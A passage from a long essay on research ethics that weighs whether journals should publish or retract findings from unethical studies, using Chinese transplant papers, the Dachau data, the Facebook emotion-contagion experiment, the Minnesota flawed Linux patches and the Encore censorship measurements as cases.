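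The analogy with illegally obtained evidence gives the wrong answer when someone could have obtained the evidence properly. American courts will generally admit such evidence if the police would inevitably have found it by lawful means. In research, the last-resort condition excludes findings that could be obtained properly, and patients usually lose little by waiting for a study with consenting volunteers.

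A strict rule of exclusion also doesn't distinguish small wrongs from great ones. Ohio's highest court let Mapp's conviction stand because the police had not used "brutal or offensive physical force" to take the evidence from her person. The U.S. Supreme Court excluded the evidence anyway. A journal that copied this rule would treat a team that misled Reddit users with a one-dollar award the same way as a surgeon who killed a prisoner for his heart. The rule may be sensible for police, who need to know in advance exactly what they may do.

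### Past and continuing wrongs

Some reasons may justify using findings from an abuse that has ended, but Higgins and colleagues argue that those reasons fail while the abuse continues. A doctor who relies on the Dachau data can say that nobody will freeze another prisoner because of it, but one who relies on a current transplant paper cannot be sure that no more prisoners will be harmed as a result. Higgins and colleagues argue that using such a paper shows too little concern for possible future victims and undermines efforts to deter the surgeons.

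In *Clamping down on unethical research*, a blog post about their article, Higgins, Rogers and colleagues (2020) say that nobody can currently verify that any Chinese transplant research uses only organs from volunteers. They therefore want journals to refuse all of it for now. They also propose an international summit to decide what should happen next.

This argument depends on whether the abuse is continuing, which is disputed. China's government says it stopped using executed prisoners' organs in 2015. Matas (2019), in *Ostracism or engagement in combating unethical medical research*, objects that Chinese law still formally allowed doctors to take organs from unclaimed bodies without consent. But Matas campaigns on the issue, and the law does not show how often doctors did this. Cook's findings do not settle the question either, because the papers she followed up end in 2015. They show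 that surgeons escaped punishment for past killings, which might make future killings more likely, but they do not show that the killings continued.

If China did stop using prisoners' organs in 2015, papers about earlier transplants concern a past wrong. The incentive argument would still have some force, because the surgeons could gain from publication and other doctors could see that they had. The difference between past and continuing wrongs is partly one of degree. The argument is weakest for the Dachau experiments, since the experimenters and their state are gone, and strongest for a hospital that is still killing prisoners. A team that has finished its only covert experiment but hopes for a promotion falls between the two.

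A complete moratorium may also weaken the incentive it is meant to create. If journals reject every Chinese transplant paper, a surgeon who carefully obtains consent gets no more credit than one who does not ask. Caplan, Rockman and Turka, editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, announced a narrower rule, under which they would not consider transplant papers unless the authors showed that the donor had consented without coercion. This rewards surgeons who obtain consent and can prove it. Higgins and colleagues would reply that no proof from inside the current system is good enough. If they are right, the narrower rule would lead to the same rejections for now, but surgeons would at least know what they had to prove.

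### The complicity argument

Higgins and colleagues also argue that people who use the research, whether by publishing or citing it, become complicit in the continuing harm. In their view, a journal that leaves a paper unretracted implicitly condones the research, and a scientist who cites it rewards the surgeons. Keeping the data in circulation also makes it easier for other researchers, policymakers and doctors to use them. Higgins and colleagues add that users incur moral taint, roughly the stain of being associated with a wrong, even one they did not help bring about.

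Critics of this kind of argument usually answer that a later user did not cause the earlier wrong. As Freedman summarises their reply for the Nazi case, the Dachau doctors did not freeze prisoners so that Canadian scientists could design survival suits forty years later, and using the data to save sailors is contrary to what the Nazis wanted. This reply is good for Dachau but weak for a practice that is still going on. A surgeon who operates next year may well expect to publish, partly because journals published his last paper.

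A journal can share some responsibility for a practice by rewarding it with publication, even if the surgeon would have operated anyway. Similarly, someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle does wrong even if the thief had other buyers waiting. But the journal's share is surely much smaller than it would be if the surgeon had killed someone to get the paper published. So how serious the complicity is depends partly on the same doubtful facts as the incentive argument.

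The charge is weaker still against a doctor who learns something from a transplant paper and quietly uses it to treat a patient, because the surgeons get no citation and will never hear of it. Freedman distinguishes between citing data, relying on them in practice, and taking ideas for further research from them, and thinks nobody could prevent the last once the data are public. Only citation clearly rewards the original researchers. But the doctor's silence means that later users may not learn where the knowledge came from, a problem also seen with the Dachau data.

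Two published responses took different views of the proposal. *Is it unethical to publish data from Chinese transplant research?* agrees that taking prisoners' organs without consent is a crime against humanity and that using data from such research raises hard moral questions, but it expresses reservations about the argument for a moratorium. A person can consistently hold both views, because condemning the crime does not settle whether a journal should publish what someone learned from it, especially if the paper could help patients who had no part in the crime.

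Bramstedt, by contrast, supported Higgins and colleagues. She argued that ethics committees never allow researchers to use data collected without the required approval, that courts generally exclude illegally gathered evidence, and that journals should do the same. She warned that publishing such data would encourage an attitude of "anything goes". Her appeal to the courts has the same problems as Beecher's. Her point about committees is better, because it would be odd for a journal to publish data that the researchers' own committee would have forbidden them to use. But it shows only that refusing to publish would be consistent with the committees' rule, and someone who doubts that journals should refuse useful data may also doubt that rule.

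### Weighing a finding against further violations

A simple formula can illustrate the trade-off behind the incentive argument. Publication does more good than harm only if

(1 − r)V > n × h

Here V is the value of the finding, and r is the share of that value that researchers could obtain ethically, so the left side is what people would lose if they relied on ethical research alone. On the right side, n is the number of further violations that publication leads to, and h is the harm of each one, so their product is the harm that publication would cause. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula shows which facts matter.

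For the Dachau data, n is close to zero. If the data were accurate, publication could pass this test even if they added only a little to what doctors can learn from volunteers and patients. For the transplant papers, h is the killing of a prisoner. Surgeons elsewhere can study people who received organs from volunteers, so r is probably high for ordinary questions such as how long patients survive. Even a small n would then make the harm larger than the benefit. But if surgeons ignore what journals do, n is zero for these papers too, and any of them that contains something new would pass. The evidence on deterrence is so thin that an editor could not say with confidence whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

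Editors should estimate n for a general practice of accepting such papers, rather than for each paper alone, and compare it with the value of all the findings they would lose by rejecting them. One more paper among hundreds will hardly persuade anyone to kill a prisoner, so its n will always look negligible. But if every editor reasons this way, surgeons learn that journals will publish whatever they send.

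The formula leaves out the distress of a victim's family on seeing the results treated as ordinary science, and the use that investigators might make of a published paper as evidence. One could add terms for these, but accounting for who benefits and who suffers would be harder. Patients in one country might gain from a finding while prisoners in another face the further violations, yet the total would be the same if the same people had both the benefit and the risk.

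Most importantly, the formula omits duties that apply regardless of how many lives would be saved. Suppose a paper would save ten patients but lead a surgeon to kill one more prisoner. If every life counts equally, the formula allows publication. Many people would say that an editor must not reward a killing, however many patients benefit, because it is wrong to sacrifice the prisoner for them. Others would answer that the surgeon alone is responsible for what he does next, and that the editor's duty is to the patients, which favors publication.

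Beecher's proposal seems to rest more on duty than on a calculation of consequences, since he wanted journals to refuse improperly obtained data even if they were valuable. An editor who agrees with him does not need to estimate n, and weak evidence about deterrence would not change her mind. But she has to be willing to refuse a finding even when doing so protects no future victim and deprives a patient who needs it.

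## The Facebook emotion study and the middle positions of medical ethics

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known international code of medical research ethics, takes the same position as Beecher. Under the declaration, reports of research that breaks its principles "should not be accepted for publication", with no exception for valuable data. The rule covered "experimentation" in older versions but now covers "research", which in the declaration includes studies of identifiable human data.

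Few editors could follow this rule strictly. The declaration also requires researchers to register a study in a public database before they recruit anyone, so a journal would have to reject a harmless and useful trial that was registered a week late. Researchers must also make their results public, including disappointing ones. A researcher who has run an unethical study seems unable to do this if journals must reject her work, but she could post her results in a public database instead. Doctors would then have the data, and she would get little credit for them. The repository that Bülow and his co-authors propose would work similarly.

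### An exception for saving lives

The American Medical Association's *Release of data from unethical experiments* (2022) gives the background to Opinion 7.2.2 of the association's ethics code, a less absolute rule on data from "cruel and inhumane experiments" such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study. Under it, doctors should "virtually never" publish such data, but may do so in rare cases, under strict conditions.

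Scientists must have validated the data by rigorous analysis. The contradictory records of deaths at Dachau would fail this test. The programme chair's chatbot paper might pass, since a second team could run the same debates with volunteers. But tainted data are often less needed when they are easier to validate. If the volunteers gave the same result, the second study would provide the evidence ethically and make the original paper unnecessary.

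The data must also be the only data of their kind, and doctors must rely on ethical research instead if it could achieve the same ends. This is a strict form of the last-resort condition because it covers findings researchers could still obtain as well as those they already have. The opinion does not specify how long patients should wait for the ethical study or how much it may cost.

Finally, human lives must "certainly" be lost without the knowledge. Hardly any single finding could meet that standard. Schweikart and Chaet (2021), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions*, describe a surgeon who was preparing to operate on a patient with unbearable nerve pain. She consulted an atlas of the nerves that artists had drawn from the bodies of people executed by the Nazis, and the patient was free of pain for the first time in years. Most people would probably think she was right to use the atlas.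 But her patient was not dying, so on a literal reading of the opinion she should not have used it. Caplan's version of the condition handles this case better because it also covers disability and intense suffering.

The American Medical Association gives authors, reviewers and editors four further duties when they use such data. They should disclose that the experiments fell short of ethical standards, describe plainly what was unethical about them, give compelling reasons for using the data, and pay respect to the victims. If the scientists who cited the Dachau report had done this, their readers would have known where the numbers came from. But an author can condemn an experiment and still publish a paper using its data, so these duties do little to remove the incentive.

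Kirkwood thinks Opinion 7.2.2 should also cover who produced the data and who would gain from their use. Jewish doctors imprisoned in the Warsaw Ghetto recorded how starvation progressed in the people around them, and he would allow the use of their records more readily than an oppressor's. He would also check that the perpetrators' families do not profit, for instance through patents, and would look more favourably on uses that help the group that suffered. For living researchers who hope to publish, who gains may matter more than anything already in the opinion.

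### Rejecting, retracting and attaching a note

In *Vulnerable Populations and Morally Tainted Experiments* (1997), the Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna considers three options for an editor: publish the paper, publish it with an explicit condemnation of its methods, or reject it on moral grounds. She thinks the debate has overlooked deterrence, which is especially relevant in developing countries because they seem more exposed to unethical experiments. She therefore argues that an editor should reject a paper if the researchers violated basic human rights, used deceit, or obtained consent that was not voluntary or properly informed. If the ethics are only dubious, the editor should publish the paper with a serious discussion of the suspected problems and let the authors reply.

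A published discussion would help with the grey cases that troubled Ingelfinger, since it could show other researchers where editors draw the line. But a case can be dubious because it is unclear whether the act was wrong or because it is unclear whether it happened. A transplant paper that omits where the organs came from raises only a suspicion, so Luna's policy seems to let a journal publish it with an editorial, although the suspected wrong is a killing. The researchers who gave awards to Reddit users admitted to deceit, so under the same policy an editor would have to reject their paper, although the deceit involved only a compliment and a dollar. An editor would do better to consider how bad the suspected wrong is as well as how sure she is that it occurred.

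Bülow and his co-authors give more weight to seriousness. They discuss four arguments for retracting unethical papers and find the simplest, that publishing such research is wrong in itself, rather weak. They think doubts about the researchers' trustworthiness justify investigating the science but are not enough on their own to justify retraction. Pär Segerdahl, a research ethicist at Uppsala University, considers the other two arguments the strongest. One is that retraction communicates that unethical research is unacceptable, which can deter researchers. The other is that a journal becomes complicit by publishing unethical research, because it helps the researchers complete their project and benefits from doing so.

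The complicity argument is a stronger reason to reject unethical papers than to retract them. A journal that retracts a paper after ten years stops adding to the authors' reputation but cannot undo the help it has already given. The communication argument works only if researchers know the policy in advance. Bülow and his co-authors, who make these arguments in *Why unethical papers should be retracted*, also review publishers' policies and find that many journals have no explicit rule on unethical research.

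The authors therefore recommend retraction notices that explain how and to what extent the research was unethical. For a paper that is unethical in some respect but not badly enough to retract, they recommend attaching an editorial note. Such a note serves a different purpose from an expression of concern, because a journal could be certain that a team deceived its subjects and still think a note was enough.

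### What editors say they do

The survey in *The publication of ethically uncertain research* suggests that editors are less strict in practice than in principle. In late 2007 the researchers emailed 25 questions to the chief editors of 103 English-language medical journals. Of the 34 who replied, 29 said they would always reject ethically uncertain work, but 11 agreed that they would publish it because some areas are grey and deserve discussion. At least six editors therefore gave both answers. Some may have taken the second question to be about hypothetical reasons, but others probably found their own rule too strict once they thought about a difficult case.

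Of the 34 editors, 27 agreed they would reject such papers to deter others from submitting them, but only 13 told their reviewers to recommend rejection on ethical grounds. In the previous five years, 29 editors had noticed ethically uncertain research in submissions, but only 21 had ever informed an author's institution and five had informed a funder. Unreported rejections probably deterred less than these editors hoped.

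Editors who promise to reject all unethical research may also be thinking mainly of cheating authors, and may not have considered what to do about a sound study that wronged its subjects. When the researchers asked for an example of unethical research, most of the editors who answered described plagiarism or publishing the same work twice. Thirty editors said they would probably notify an institution or funder about fraudulent data, but only 17 said this about missing consent.

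### The experiment on Facebook's users

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw to find out whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Within weeks Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, attached a warning titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) to the paper.

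Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts. For the experiment, software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word, so a post that read "not happy" would have counted as positive. For some users, the software left out each positive post with a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, every time they opened the feed. For other users, it left out negative posts in the same way. Users in both groups could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

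Each of these groups had its own control group, for which the software left out posts at random. The share of posts left out differed between the control groups because 46.8% of all posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one. A user who lost a tenth of the positive posts lost 4.68% of the whole feed, so the matching control user lost a random 4.68% of posts.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effects had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02, meaning that the averages of two groups differed by a fiftieth of a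 standard deviation, a common measure of how much individuals vary. The users wrote 122 million words, or roughly 200 each, so hiding positive posts reduced the average user's count of positive words by about a fifth of a word.

The average effect was so small that serious harm to most users is unlikely, though a few people who were already depressed could have been affected more. It is also unclear how much the experiment showed about emotions, because someone whose friends sound gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact without feeling any worse.

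*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* recounts how Kramer and his co-authors responded to doubts about the size of the effect. They replied that even a small effect is notable across so many people. A critic could answer that small harms add up in the same way. But the experiment lasted a week, while its findings could influence how Facebook designs the feed for years. So one can consistently think that the effect was too small to do much harm in the experiment but large enough to be worth knowing about.

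### Why the consent rules did not apply

None of the users knew they were in a study. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that accepting Facebook's data policy, as every user must, amounted to informed consent. This consent did not meet the Common Rule's usual standard, since nobody told the users what the study was for or that they could refuse. But as Verma explained, Facebook had no obligation to follow the rule because it was a private company. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) describes how President Clinton and a federal advisory committee had favoured extending the rule to private research. Opponents thought this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, particularly because most of the added studies would carry little risk.

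Cornell's ethics committee decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told The Atlantic that the authors had described their data to her as a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch. But the paper lists all three authors as designers of the research, which suggests that the Cornell researchers did more than analyse existing data.

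Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", in which a university outsources enough of a study to an unregulated company to avoid both review and consent. Grimmelmann, a law professor, also wrote to Maryland's attorney general, hoping the state would enforce its law against such experiments. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that his interpretation of the law would make even basic product changes legally risky in many industries. Whatever the law required, PNAS could have refused the paper under its own policy that authors must follow the Common Rule.

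In his notice, Verma defended the decision to publish, given what the authors had told the editors, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Retraction Watch found the notice hard to parse because it was unclear what further information would have changed the journal's decision. Some critics wanted PNAS to retract the paper, according to Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, but the journal did not.

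### What the middle positions imply for the paper

Opinion 7.2.2 would rule out the paper if it applied, because no lives depended on the result and Facebook could probably have obtained it ethically. Researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups. For *d* = 0.02 that is 40,000 people, or 160,000 for all four groups. Facebook had hundreds of millions of users, so it could have asked some of them to agree to occasional experiments on their feeds without revealing what each one tested. Volunteers might differ from other users, but random assignment would still make the groups comparable with one another.

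However, the opinion was written about cruel experiments, and hiding some posts for a week was not cruel. The study's likely harm was so small that it would be strange to allow publication only if lives depended on the finding. The duty of disclosure fits the case better. Kramer and his co-authors could have told readers that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part and that no ethics committee had approved the experiment in advance. Instead, they described acceptance of the data policy as informed consent. An accurate statement would have been a small burden, and it would have made other researchers less likely to copy the method in the belief that it was acceptable.

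The World Medical Association's rule covers medical research, but an editor who extended it to psychology would have had to reject the paper. Luna's policy would also support rejection if the editor thought that users who accepted a data policy had consented without proper information. But ethicists disagreed in 2014 about whether the study was wrong at all, and an editor might reasonably have called the case dubious and published the paper with a critique and the authors' reply. This would have been better than what PNAS did, because readers would have seen the objections along with the results.

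The policy of Bülow and his co-authors comes closest to what PNAS did. The study was not seriously unethical compared with the transplant papers, so a note was a proportionate response. But the notice that Facebook's practices "may" have fallen short suggested more doubt about the missing consent than there was. A clearer note would have said that the users had not given informed consent, that the authors were wrong to claim they had, and that the likely harm was small.

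### Whether criticism drives experiments underground

Some ethicists feared that the outcry would do more damage than the experiment. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and five co-authors, supported by more than two dozen other ethicists, published a comment in *Nature* titled "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground". One of the co-authors, the philosopher Alex London, explained his view in Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014). He thought Facebook should have sought an ethics committee's review. He also thought it would have been better to ask for explicit consent, but that this was not necessary because users could reasonably expect the company to adjust how it ranked posts.

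Their warning leads to what might be called the secrecy reply to the incentive argument. A company tests its product to improve it, and would do so even if no journal existed. If it gets into trouble only when it publishes, it may keep experimenting and stop publishing. Winston Chiong, writing in 2014 for KevinMD, a website for doctors, pointed out that Facebook would have avoided the controversy if it had studied how to manipulate users' emotions only for internal purposes. Public criticism began because the company tried to answer a general scientific question and published the answer.

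The strength of the reply depends on why a company runs each experiment. Suppose a company runs a hundred experiments a year on its users and publishes two of them. If it would have run those two anyway, a journal that refuses them protects nobody, and the public learns nothing. If it ran them only because some academics wanted a paper, refusal would prevent those two experiments but not the other 98. The Facebook study seems to have had both motives. Its authors describe it as one of the tests the company uses to learn what users find engaging, but a company interested only in engagement had little need to measure emotional contagion or involve two Cornell researchers.

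The evidence that criticism leads to secrecy is thin because outsiders cannot count secret experiments. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports the suspicion that companies kept running such studies but stopped talking about them. It adds that the debate may have helped bring about an ethical review process at Facebook. The dating site OkCupid is a counterexample. In July 2014, during the outcry, it announced that it had told some badly matched users that they were good matches, to see what would happen. One brash company is weak evidence about the rest, but its announcement shows that criticism does not silence every company and that companies can publicize results without a journal.

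If PNAS had refused the paper, critics might never have heard of the experiment, and Facebook would have had less reason to improve its review process. This supports publishing a mild case with a frank note, but it doesn't justify sparing the researchers from criticism, even if a company will report its experiments only when nobody complains.

Critics of the secrecy reply point out that companies already keep most of their research private. An article in Slate (2015) asked how many other studies Facebook had run but never made public, and whether their results might have been less flattering. Even if journals welcomed every corporate study, companies could still submit only the ones that made them look good. The article noted that medical regulators increasingly require researchers to disclose all clinical trials, whatever the results. A similar law for experiments on users would do more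 to prevent secrecy than lenient journals would, because companies would have to disclose their studies. Without such a law, editors still have to decide whether to publish the few studies that companies submit.

Grimmelmann's worry about laundering is harder to answer. If journals accept data from any company that had no duty to seek consent, a professor whose own committee would reject an experiment can ask a company to run it. A journal could prevent this by applying the Common Rule whenever a university researcher helped design a study, while still publishing purely corporate studies with a note.

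One drawback of such a rule is that academics might avoid corporate experiments altogether. Levine observes in *what the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics* that if Hancock and his colleagues had stayed away, Facebook might have gone ahead with no review or scrutiny at all. But their involvement brought little scrutiny in this case, because Cornell's committee never reviewed the design. Scholars also have their own reasons to want clearer rules. Many respondents to the survey in *United in Big Data?* complained that private firms face fewer restrictions than they do, and according to the article, academics who work with companies may be accused of evading regulation.

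### The A/B illusion

Meyer also defended the experiment itself. Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they randomly give each user one of two versions of a product and compare the results. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) argues that responsible innovators should keep testing what they do, and that people are wrong to find such a test more suspicious than giving everyone one untested version. She calls this mistake the A/B illusion.

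Suppose an employer could send all its staff either of two letters about saving for retirement, and nobody would object to either. If it sends each letter to a random half and counts who starts saving, everyone gets a letter the employer could have sent to all of them, and the employer learns which one works. Meyer's *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) introduces an article, written with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, that defends such tests even when the participants have not consented. On this view, an employer that guesses which letter to send treats its staff worse than one that runs the test.

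Facebook had always filtered the News Feed, and nobody knew how the filter affected people's moods. Some researchers thought that friends' cheerful posts made readers feel lonely, while others expected cheerfulness to spread. According to Nautilus, Meyer pointed out that launching the platform had already changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their well-being. It would be odd to let Facebook influence a billion people's moods unintentionally but forbid it to study that influence.

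In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer later tested whether people have this illusion and found that they often objected to a comparison of two policies that they did not mind separately. But another study, *Critical Condition*, reports a contrary finding that people do not dislike a corporate experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. If that is right, many of Facebook's critics may have been objecting to the removal of good news from one group's feeds, and would have disliked it even if the company had done the same to everyone.

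Meyer's defence of the Facebook study works when a company could acceptably give either version of the feed to everyone, but it is weak where the company's purpose matters. An ordinary ranking formula might happen to hide cheerful posts, and few people would call that wrong. Hiding them to see whether users become sadder is harder to accept, even if the feed looks the same, because the company is then treating a possible harm to its users as something to measure.

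Other critics object to the lack of consent regardless of what the two versions were. Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* argues that people can reasonably regard being studied without consent as a harm in itself, and that researchers should aim higher than being less bad than Tuskegee. A post for the LSE likewise defends informed consent in large online experiments as a way to protect privacy and autonomy. Meyer could answer that users have no more control when a company changes the feed without studying the results. That is true, but it may be a reason to give users more control in both cases.

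One way to do so without spoiling an experiment is to ask some users about it beforehand. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, published in 2025, recommends involving users in decisions about the ethics of such studies. A panel of Facebook users could have judged whether a week of gloomier posts was acceptable, but it could not have consented on behalf of the 689,003 people in the experiment.

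Meyer's defence does not justify the experiment in the chair's chatbot paper. The researchers were not comparing two acceptable options, because the forum's members would hardly have agreed to let disguised chatbots argue with all of them, and the researchers had no right to change the forum. The secrecy reply does not justify the experiment much either, because academics have little reason to run a covert experiment they cannot publish. Both arguments apply better to an AI company that compares two versions of its own chatbot and discovers that one leaves lonely users more distressed. The company would probably have run the test even if it could not publish the result, and publishing it could make its competitors' users safer.

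## Flawed Linux patches, covert censorship tests and a hijacked-device census

Cornell's ethics committee saw no need to review the Facebook study, and committees often decide the same about computing research. Researchers who probe a program or a network can truthfully say they are collecting data about machines, but their experiments can also deceive the people who maintain the program or get the network's users into trouble with the police.

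*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, is the main American guidance on such cases. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) summarises its four principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and giving extra protection to those less able to do so. Beneficence means keeping possible harms as small, and making possible benefits as large, as the research allows. Justice means sharing risks and benefits fairly. Respect for law and the public interest means generally obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

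Most of this resembles medical ethics, but under the Menlo Report researchers should consider everyone their work affects, whether or not they count as subjects. Narayanan and Zevenbergen, in *No Encore for Encore?*, quote its suggestion that committees should think in terms of "human-harming research". Two conferences and a scattered group of network researchers made different decisions about what to do with studies that fell short of these principles.

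### Flawed patches for Linux

Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, to the Linux operating system, and developers called maintainers review it and decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to find out whether a malicious contributor could get a security flaw past the maintainers by hiding it in a patch that seemed to fix something minor. They studied existing bugs to learn what makes a flaw hard to notice, wrote several flawed patches, and sent them to the maintainers from anonymous email accounts.

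They submitted their paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. IEEE S&P (2021) later stated publicly that all four reviewers had recommended acceptance and that their scores put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

In November 2020 the researchers posted their abstract on Twitter, and critics objected that they had experimented on the maintainers. The conference's chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics committee, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The conference then kept the paper.

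The ethics committee's decision is hard to accept. The maintainers are living people, and the researchers contacted them under false names to see how they would respond. One could argue that the researchers were studying Linux's review process and not any individual, and the conference's own programme committee never agreed on the question. Its members did find, from the paperwork, that the researchers had not told the ethics committee enough about the experiment. The researchers also asked for review after the experiment was over, when the ethics committee could no longer protect anyone. The conference now says that it was a mistake to let them ask so late.

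In an open letter, security researchers Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues warned that a flawed patch might do damage because automated systems may copy it, once accepted, into other releases of the software without copying the later correction. They asked the conference to reconsider.

It did not investigate thoroughly until April 2021, when a separate project by the same group revived the argument. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees Linux's stable releases, banned the entire university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Developers then had to check the university's earlier patches, including many unrelated to the experiment. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that over 80 people helped, and that Kroah-Hartman reversed 37 of the more than 150 patches. The Linux Foundation's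 advisory board found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux. So the experiment probably harmed no Linux users, but it created a lot of work for the developers and made them distrust honest contributors.

The ban was crude because it also penalised students and staff who had deceived nobody, but it was much faster and more certain than anything journals did about the transplant papers. Within weeks, the university issued the *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (University of Minnesota, 2021), which apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. A research community can evidently punish a wrong without controlling any journal if it controls something else that researchers need.

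After more than 170 recorded exchanges among its members, the programme committee concluded that the paper did not follow the Menlo Report. It found that the researchers had overridden the autonomy of people affected by the study and could have learned as much with less risk. Members were also troubled that the researchers had not debriefed the maintainers. The chairs planned a vote on retracting the paper, but the researchers withdrew it first.

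Science lost very little from the withdrawal. The researchers had sent five patches, but one was unrelated to the study and sent by accident, and another turned out to be valid, so the maintainers accepted it. The maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. Even if they had, three attempts would tell us almost nothing about how often they catch such flaws. If they normally accepted 63% of such patches, they would still reject three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³). The result is therefore compatible both with reviewers catching nearly every flawed patch and with their missing most of them.

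The programme committee found the paper's account of these patches ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and its main claims unconvincing. The original reviewers had missed these problems because reviewers seldom inspect source code. Without the ethics complaints, the conference would probably have published a weak result as one of its best papers.

### Whether the reviewers may know

The Minnesota researchers had a reason for secrecy, since a maintainer who knows the next patch contains a planted flaw will read it much more carefully than usual.

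However, maintainers can know that a test is coming without knowing which patch it is. Suppose a large project's maintainers agree to receive five flawed patches at unknown times during the next year, among about 2,000 real ones. Only about one patch in 400 would be a test, and hardly anyone can stay unusually alert for a year. Someone outside the test would keep a list of the flawed patches and block any that the maintainers accepted, because people who run Linux have not agreed to take part. This plan would work badly for a small project that receives one patch a week, since five tests among fifty patches would be hard to forget.

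If asking every maintainer for permission is impractical, researchers could ask only the project's leaders, who could stop a dangerous patch and tell everyone the truth afterwards. The leaders' permission would not be the maintainers' consent, but it would make the deception more like an employer checking its staff's work.

The programme committee suggested a simulated project instead, and thought it would have been at least as good scientifically. If 60 volunteers each reviewed ten patches, the researchers would have 600 decisions to analyse. Volunteers who expect flaws would be more suspicious than real maintainers, so if they caught every flaw, nobody could be sure that real maintainers would too. But if they still missed a third of the flaws, busy maintainers would presumably miss at least as many, which would establish the danger. Secrecy is therefore most useful for showing that a review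 process works, and the Minnesota researchers hardly needed it because they wanted to show that review can fail.

For 2022, the conference promised a standing ethics committee that would examine any paper flagged by authors or reviewers and could reject it whatever its technical merit. University approval would not exempt a paper. The Linux Foundation's advisory board also recommended writing a best-practices guide with researchers' help, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. These changes are the clearest evidence in the three cases that an outcome affected later practice, though they do not show that researchers later deceived fewer maintainers.

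### Encore's unwitting visitors

Encore could have harmed people more seriously, and those people had even less reason to suspect they were part of an experiment. It measured internet censorship, which governments often conceal and outsiders find hard to observe. Earlier tools relied on volunteers in the country concerned to install special software. Few people did, and doing so could be risky.

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) measures web censorship without such volunteers. A website's owner adds a line of code to a page. When someone opens the page, the code makes her browser quietly request something, such as a small image, from another site that her government may be blocking. Her browser then reports whether the image loaded. At least 17 website owners installed the code, and the researchers collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries.

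An image may fail to load for many reasons besides blocking, so Burnett and Feamster needed a statistical test. They assumed that at least 70% of attempts succeed when nobody is blocking a site. They counted a site as blocked in a country if, on that assumption, the chance of so few successes was at most 5%, and if other countries showed no similar shortfall. With ten attempts, for instance, four or fewer successes would suggest blocking. They found that Pakistan, Iran and China were blocking YouTube, and China and Iran were also blocking Twitter and Facebook. People already knew about these blocks, so the results showed that the method worked but revealed little new about censorship.

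Encore could put visitors at risk because a censor could not easily tell its requests from their own. Someone in China who opened a professor's home page might appear to have sought out the site of a banned religious group. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that officials might take this as support for the group, or even treat the measurements as espionage. They also quote the leader of Tor, a project that helps people avoid surveillance, as saying there is "little reprisal against passive consumers of information". But governments vary widely, and Burnett and Feamster admit that nobody has reliable facts about the risk.

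The Encore researchers did reduce the risk to visitors. In March 2014 they began with a list of more than 300 web addresses and started discussing the ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. They shortened the list in April. In May, out of ethical concern, they limited the measurements to a few sites, and the published paper reports results only for Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Ordinary pages routinely make browsers contact these three, for example to display a "like" button, so Encore's requests would hardly stand out. But for the first several weeks, visitors had faced whatever risk the longer lists carried.

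The researchers also became more cautious about what they tried to publish. Two days after the May restriction, they submitted a paper to another conference. It still used results from the March list and met with scepticism. Their next submission used the April list, and the one to SIGCOMM, a prestigious networking conference, used the May list. The conferences may have influenced which data the researchers reported, but the restriction that best protected visitors came before any of these submissions, so advice during the study probably helped visitors more than the conferences' later judgments.

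### Why they did not ask for consent

Burnett and Feamster give several reasons for not seeking visitors' consent. They would have had to explain, in many languages, how browsers contact other sites, and far fewer people would have taken part. They also argue that consent never reduces the risk and may increase it, because a visitor who has agreed to the test can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it.

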